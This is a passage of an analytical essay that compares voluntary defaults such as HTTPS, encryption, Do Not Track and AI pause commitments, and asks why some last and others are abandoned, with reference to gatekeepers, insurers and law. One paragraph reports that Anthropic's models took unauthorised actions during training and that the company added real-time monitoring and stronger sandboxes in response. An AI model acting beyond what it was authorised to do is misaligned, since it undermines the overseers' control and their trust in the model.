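| HTTPS | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Encryption on WhatsApp | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Encryption on Instagram | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Option removed |
| Automatic updates | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Lasted |
| Do Not Track | No | No | No | No | No | No | Ignored |
| Responsible Care's pollution code | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No benefit found |
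| Braking pledge | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Kept |
| No training on personal chats | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Reversed |
| Safety tests before release | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Common but uneven |
| Pause commitments | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Weakened |

The scores are judgements, and people who knew only the start of each story might have scored some cases differently.

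### Direct gain and visibility

All four defaults that lasted benefited the firms that adopted them, while the five that failed brought firms almost no benefit. The clearest evidence comes from comparing how the same company treats different customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub have the same technology and much the same competitors whether they serve organisations or individuals, but they exclude customers' data from training by default only for organisations, whose business they could lose.

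HTTPS spread even to sites that had little to gain from it, once certificates were free and browsers warned visitors about sites without it. A default probably lasts most easily when adopters benefit directly, but a penalty for not adopting it can also make it last.

Gains are also easy to find in hindsight. Much of encryption's current value to WhatsApp comes from a reputation that the default created, so someone judging in 2014 whether the company stood to gain might well have answered "No".

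Visible adoption helps when the pressure has to come from outside. Critics could single out a lagging carmaker long before the deadline, whereas the chemical industry's laggards were much harder to identify. But visibility did not stop Instagram from ending its encryption option or Anthropic from ending its old policy on personal chats, even though the press covered both changes. Software makers had reason to adopt automatic updates even if nobody was watching, because updates cut their support costs.

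### Penalties and falling costs

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are the closest thing to an experiment among these cases. The signals are almost identical, but only Global Privacy Control is backed by law and won much compliance.

The defaults in WhatsApp and self-updating software lasted without a gatekeeper to impose a penalty, so a penalty isn't always necessary. But it seems necessary where the direct gain is negligible, because every default in the table that lasted had either a penalty or a direct gain. Gatekeepers also act in their own interests, which is why Google enforced encryption but kept third-party cookies.

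Falling costs helped HTTPS most, partly by making browser warnings more effective. Suppose the warnings would cost a small site $100 a year in lost business. Its owner would not pay $178 a year for a certificate to avoid them, but would probably install a free one. Low cost wasn't enough to keep encryption on Instagram, where Meta removed it despite already running similar systems on WhatsApp and Messenger. Falling costs seem to help defaults last without being necessary. Rising costs are a more serious problem, and the strongest AI safeguards get more expensive as models improve.

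### Dropping a default, and rivals who carry on

The contrast between WhatsApp and Instagram supports the idea that a default lasts when dropping it would hurt the company, but that idea is nearly a tautology. It is useful only if someone can judge the harm beforehand, for example by asking whether the protection is on for everyone and whether customers chose the product partly because of it. By that standard, Anthropic's pause commitment was weak from the start, because people who pay for programming help would hardly notice if the commitment disappeared.

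Companies that adopted the four lasting defaults also lost nothing to rivals that didn't. A shop that encrypts its pages, for example, is no worse off when a competitor doesn't. But an advertising company that stops tracking people loses money to competitors that continue, and an AI developer that pauses may lose customers to those that don't. Instagram's encryption met this condition and Meta dropped it anyway, so the condition isn't sufficient. It does look necessary for an expensive default that depends on goodwill alone. A law or a gatekeeper that covers every rival can create this condition.

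In 2026 two AI companies slowed down while rivals kept going, which seems to break this pattern. OpenAI's framework still contained a pause commitment in August, when the company held back some of its work on Astra for a few weeks. Anthropic had given up its own commitment in February, and its current policy left it free to keep training. Yet on 30 November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions).

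The length of the delay seems to have mattered more than the wording of either policy. As an invented example, suppose a company values the extra safety at $3 billion, and each week of delay costs it $20 million if its rivals also wait and $100 million if they don't. A six-week delay costs at most $600 million, so the company accepts it whatever its rivals do. A two-year delay costs about $2.1 billion if its rivals wait and $10.4 billion if they don't, so the company accepts it only if its rivals wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays of weeks, but Anthropic dropped its promise when it feared that the delay could last years.

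*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought a short delay would cost little, or would even help the company's reputation at a time when, according to Nolan, criticism from AI safety advocates was mounting. But the company had been listed for only eleven days, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how much caution costs.

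### Fear of law, public shocks and the choice of cases

Companies may protect people voluntarily because they expect the government to force them to otherwise. Political scientists call this expectation the shadow of hierarchy. Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves, but once an agreement had prevented the law, they were under little pressure to carry it out. The two industries' results differed because their market incentives differed.

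Fear of regulation may have produced several of the pledges described here. Advertisers promised to honour Do Not Track while the US consumer-protection agency was calling for such a system, and carmakers signed a pledge that their regulator had brokered. But that fear doesn't explain why only the carmakers kept their promise. Carmakers could sell safer cars, whereas advertisers had nothing to sell in return for tracking fewer people.

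Fear of regulation did not drive WhatsApp or the makers of self-updating software either. Governments mostly pushed WhatsApp in the opposite direction. The threat of regulation can also backfire. In Europe's intermodal transport industry, which combines road, rail and water to move goods, the sudden prospect of legislation hurt the industry's attempt to regulate itself.

The recent history of AI broadly fits the shadow of hierarchy. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment when Washington showed little interest in regulating, and both companies slowed down after the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market. But the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's own incidents became public in the same months, so timing alone can't show whether the companies slowed down out of fear of government or out of embarrassment.

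Many protections began in response to public shocks. Responsible Care followed Bhopal, and CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules in stages after its faulty update of 2024. After its models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the sandboxes (isolated systems) where its models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also agreed to an independent review with METR.

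Shocks explain less about which defaults last, because attention fades. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Bhopal did far more damage than that protest, but the pledge that followed it didn't measurably reduce members' pollution. The monitoring that AI companies built after the 2026 incidents may last longer than their pauses, because a company can keep running a system it has already paid for. However, OpenAI's monitoring uses enough computing power that abandoning it would save money.

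The table also calls for caution because its ten cases can cover at most ten of the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no conditions. The cases aren't independent either, since Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft appear in several. Every default that lasted scored at least "Partly" on both direct gain and being hard to drop, and every one that failed scored "No" on both, so the table can't show which of the two matters more.

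### Why encryption is a poor guide to AI safeguards

Encryption is a fixed technique that anyone with the right skills can check. Researchers can inspect an app, watch what it sends and confirm that the server never receives the key. A browser can verify a website's certificate in a fraction of a second and get the same answer next time. Once a company has made encryption work, a more capable phone doesn't make it useless.

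Safeguards for powerful AI models are unfinished, and a more capable model can defeat those that worked on its predecessor. They also get more expensive, whereas website certificates became free. Nobody yet knew how to provide the security that Anthropic's old policy would have required at its higher levels.

Experts may also disagree about whether a safeguard works. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports, citing people close to the matter, that government agencies had tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and approved it for launch days before its release. The government then froze the model over a capability that, according to Anthropic, rival models also had. Security experts said that fixing such a problem would take weeks, with no guarantee that others wouldn't appear. Browser makers couldn't have used warnings to spread HTTPS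 if their tests had given different results for the same site from one day to the next.

This difficulty goes beyond any single test. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) contrasts AI with air pollution, where a regulator can set a numerical limit on emissions. The risks of AI systems have many dimensions and are often hard to capture in a simple measure. AI developers would have to agree on a number before they could use it, while the chemical industry already had one and chose not to use it.

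Waiting may also be more dangerous with AI. While HTTPS spread, people had time to learn from breaches. Wildeford gives the example of a Pennsylvania dam whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. An AI catastrophe could be too large to learn from.

The experience with encryption and cookies is a reasonable guide to AI practices that resemble software settings. Anyone can check whether an AI company's stated policy is to train on personal chats unless users object, and whether the company has published a safety framework. Encryption and cookies are a much weaker guide to whether a company would hold back a dangerous model for a year.

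### Who could act as a gatekeeper for AI

Cloud and chip suppliers have the most obvious power, because training a leading model requires a very large number of specialised chips. A supplier could refuse to serve a developer that lacked agreed safeguards. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in leading developers as well as selling to them, and Google and Microsoft build competing models. Refusing a customer would cost them revenue, and refusing a competitor would look like an abuse of power.

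Cloud companies' influence may be less direct. During the June freeze, Amazon said governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions, The Irish Times reported. A cloud company may therefore affect how a government treats a developer without announcing any standard that developers could aim to meet.

Insurers have made other industries safer by refusing to cover careless customers or by charging them more. In 2026 many insurers moved towards not covering AI at all. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, found insurers preparing to exclude AI risks. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes. An insurer that refuses careful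 and careless companies alike gives none of them a reason to improve.

The market hasn't settled on that approach. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes insurers as split, with no clear standard, and warns that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Such a policy could reward safeguards, but Cowbell's covers businesses that use agents, which don't decide when a developer releases a model. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes government measures to help develop an AI insurance market.

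Insurance works least well for the largest disasters. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that private American nuclear insurers, even pooled together, offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that the government provides further cover above that. After decades of failure, cyber insurers reduced their customers' risk, but mainly by getting them to adopt old precautions such as installing updates promptly. Insurers may be able to do the same for companies that use AI carelessly, but they have little basis for judging an unfinished safeguard on a new model.

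Large customers have already secured better terms for their own data, so they have less reason to demand protection for other people's data. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, cybersecurity and technology customers were frustrated at losing access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Customers who had built their work around a model had reason to want it back quickly, which puts pressure on a developer to shorten a pause.

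App stores can enforce default settings, as Apple did with tracking. An app store could similarly require chatbots to keep training on a user's data turned off until the user agrees. It would have a harder time restricting dangerous abilities, because the store reviews only the app and the model runs on the developer's servers. Businesses also use models through the API, which bypasses the store.

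Governments can act as buyers or as authorities. The US government required HTTPS on its own websites, and an agency could likewise refuse to buy AI models without published test results. But government buyers may instead want weaker protections. Anthropic weakened its scaling policy while the US Department of Defense was threatening the company, according to the full title of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. The timing doesn't show that the threats caused the change.

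In June, the government showed that it can impose a very large penalty immediately. Its directive barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, and Anthropic responded by suspending both for everyone. But other developers could learn only that some unstated capability was unacceptable, whereas website owners who faced Chrome's warnings knew exactly what to do. An unexplained penalty may make companies cautious, but they can't learn from it which protection to adopt.

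Developers could also try to police one another, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. A joint promise to delay new models might protect the public, but it would also be an agreement to hold back products. The chemical industry's association faced a milder version of this problem when it considered penalties for its members. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give an antitrust exemption to AI companies that share information about threats. Such a narrow exemption would presumably not cover an agreement to slow down.

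Critics oppose a broader antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few large companies that could lawfully agree on the pace of AI could also agree on prices or on tests that smaller rivals would fail. A supplier that sets its own conditions doesn't need an agreement with competitors, but its power can still draw scrutiny, as Google found when it tried to remove third-party cookies.

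### Private standards or law

Mueller and Yoo make the best case for relying on private standards. They concede that such standards aren't binding and that industry can capture the bodies that write them, but argue that critics should compare standards with real governments, which also make mistakes. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given police access to encrypted communications. Few people adopted it, researchers found serious flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years. A compulsory standard with similar flaws would have been much harder to escape.

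Private standards can compete, and users can abandon the bad ones. Wi-Fi was faster than Bluetooth and had a longer range, so it became the usual way to connect devices to a local network, a role many people had expected Bluetooth to fill. Standards bodies compete too. Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were frustrated with the slow Internet Engineering Task Force, and Mueller and Yoo credit the consortium with much of the web's successful standardisation.

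The World Wide Web Consortium's Do Not Track standard failed. People who chose Wi-Fi got a faster connection themselves, whereas websites that honoured Do Not Track would have lost money to protect their visitors. Competition among standards favours those that suit the companies adopting them, so it helps spread protections that directly benefit adopters but does little for protections that benefit others, however well designed.

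Courts and legislators can give private standards some force without writing technical rules. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that Texas gives companies a legal defence if they follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. California requires only that large developers disclose how far they use such standards. Even where no AI law applies, courts often consult industry custom when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

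As more companies adopt a safeguard, a company without it finds it harder to claim that it was careful, so each adoption raises the legal risk for the rest. Conversely, if nearly every company skips a precaution, each can cite custom in its defence, much as GitHub cited industry practice when it began training on personal accounts. Courts have limited that defence, and Fryc cites cases in which companies had followed industry standards but resisted safer designs or concealed a known risk. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and Thomas argues that developers will discount the worst outcomes because they couldn't pay the damages anyway.

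Thomas thinks only a body with legal force can stop competition from undoing safety promises. He quotes Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He proposes that Congress create a new agency and require every large AI developer to join an industry-run organisation supervised by that agency, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to pass further tests before release. The organisation could suspend a model or fine its developer. It could also update minor rules at once, though the agency could reverse them.

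Compulsory membership would keep rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping safety precautions, at least rivals subject to American law. It would also reduce the antitrust problem, since Congress would have authorised the cooperation. The planned AI standards body has neither advantage so far. The danger is that a dozen powerful companies would dominate their own regulator. Thomas would add independent directors and whistleblower protections, and points out that an agency can watch a dozen companies more closely than FINRA's 3,000. He also argues that compliance costs wouldn't shut out newcomers, because training a leading model already costs billions.

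Anthropic's chief executive now wants much of this in law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation, including mandatory testing by the government or licensed organisations and, as Ortutay reports, blocking the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. He proposed this rule for every developer nine months after Anthropic dropped its own promise to stop in those circumstances. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails.

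Some critics doubt that companies should design these rules at all. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to an earlier essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown, and objects to Amodei's comparison of independent monitors at Anthropic to bank supervisors. Karpf argues that supervisors influence banks because serious government penalties back them up, while a monitor invited in by a company has no such power. Amodei's later proposal for mandatory tests partly meets this objection, but only if legislators include the penalties.

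A law can also be slow or wrong. Wildeford cites American environmental reviews, which can take four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. He argues that companies should try out a practice before legislators require it, as airlines did with safety standards that later became federal rules. Carmakers did the same with automatic braking, although the stricter federal standard is still years from taking effect. Wildeford worries that AI is developing too quickly for this approach.

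Even when the law requires a default, someone has to be able to see who complies. Many sites still ignore Global Privacy Control, although anyone can check them from a laptop. A legal threshold for AI would be harder to enforce, because the developer could dispute the test as well as the result.
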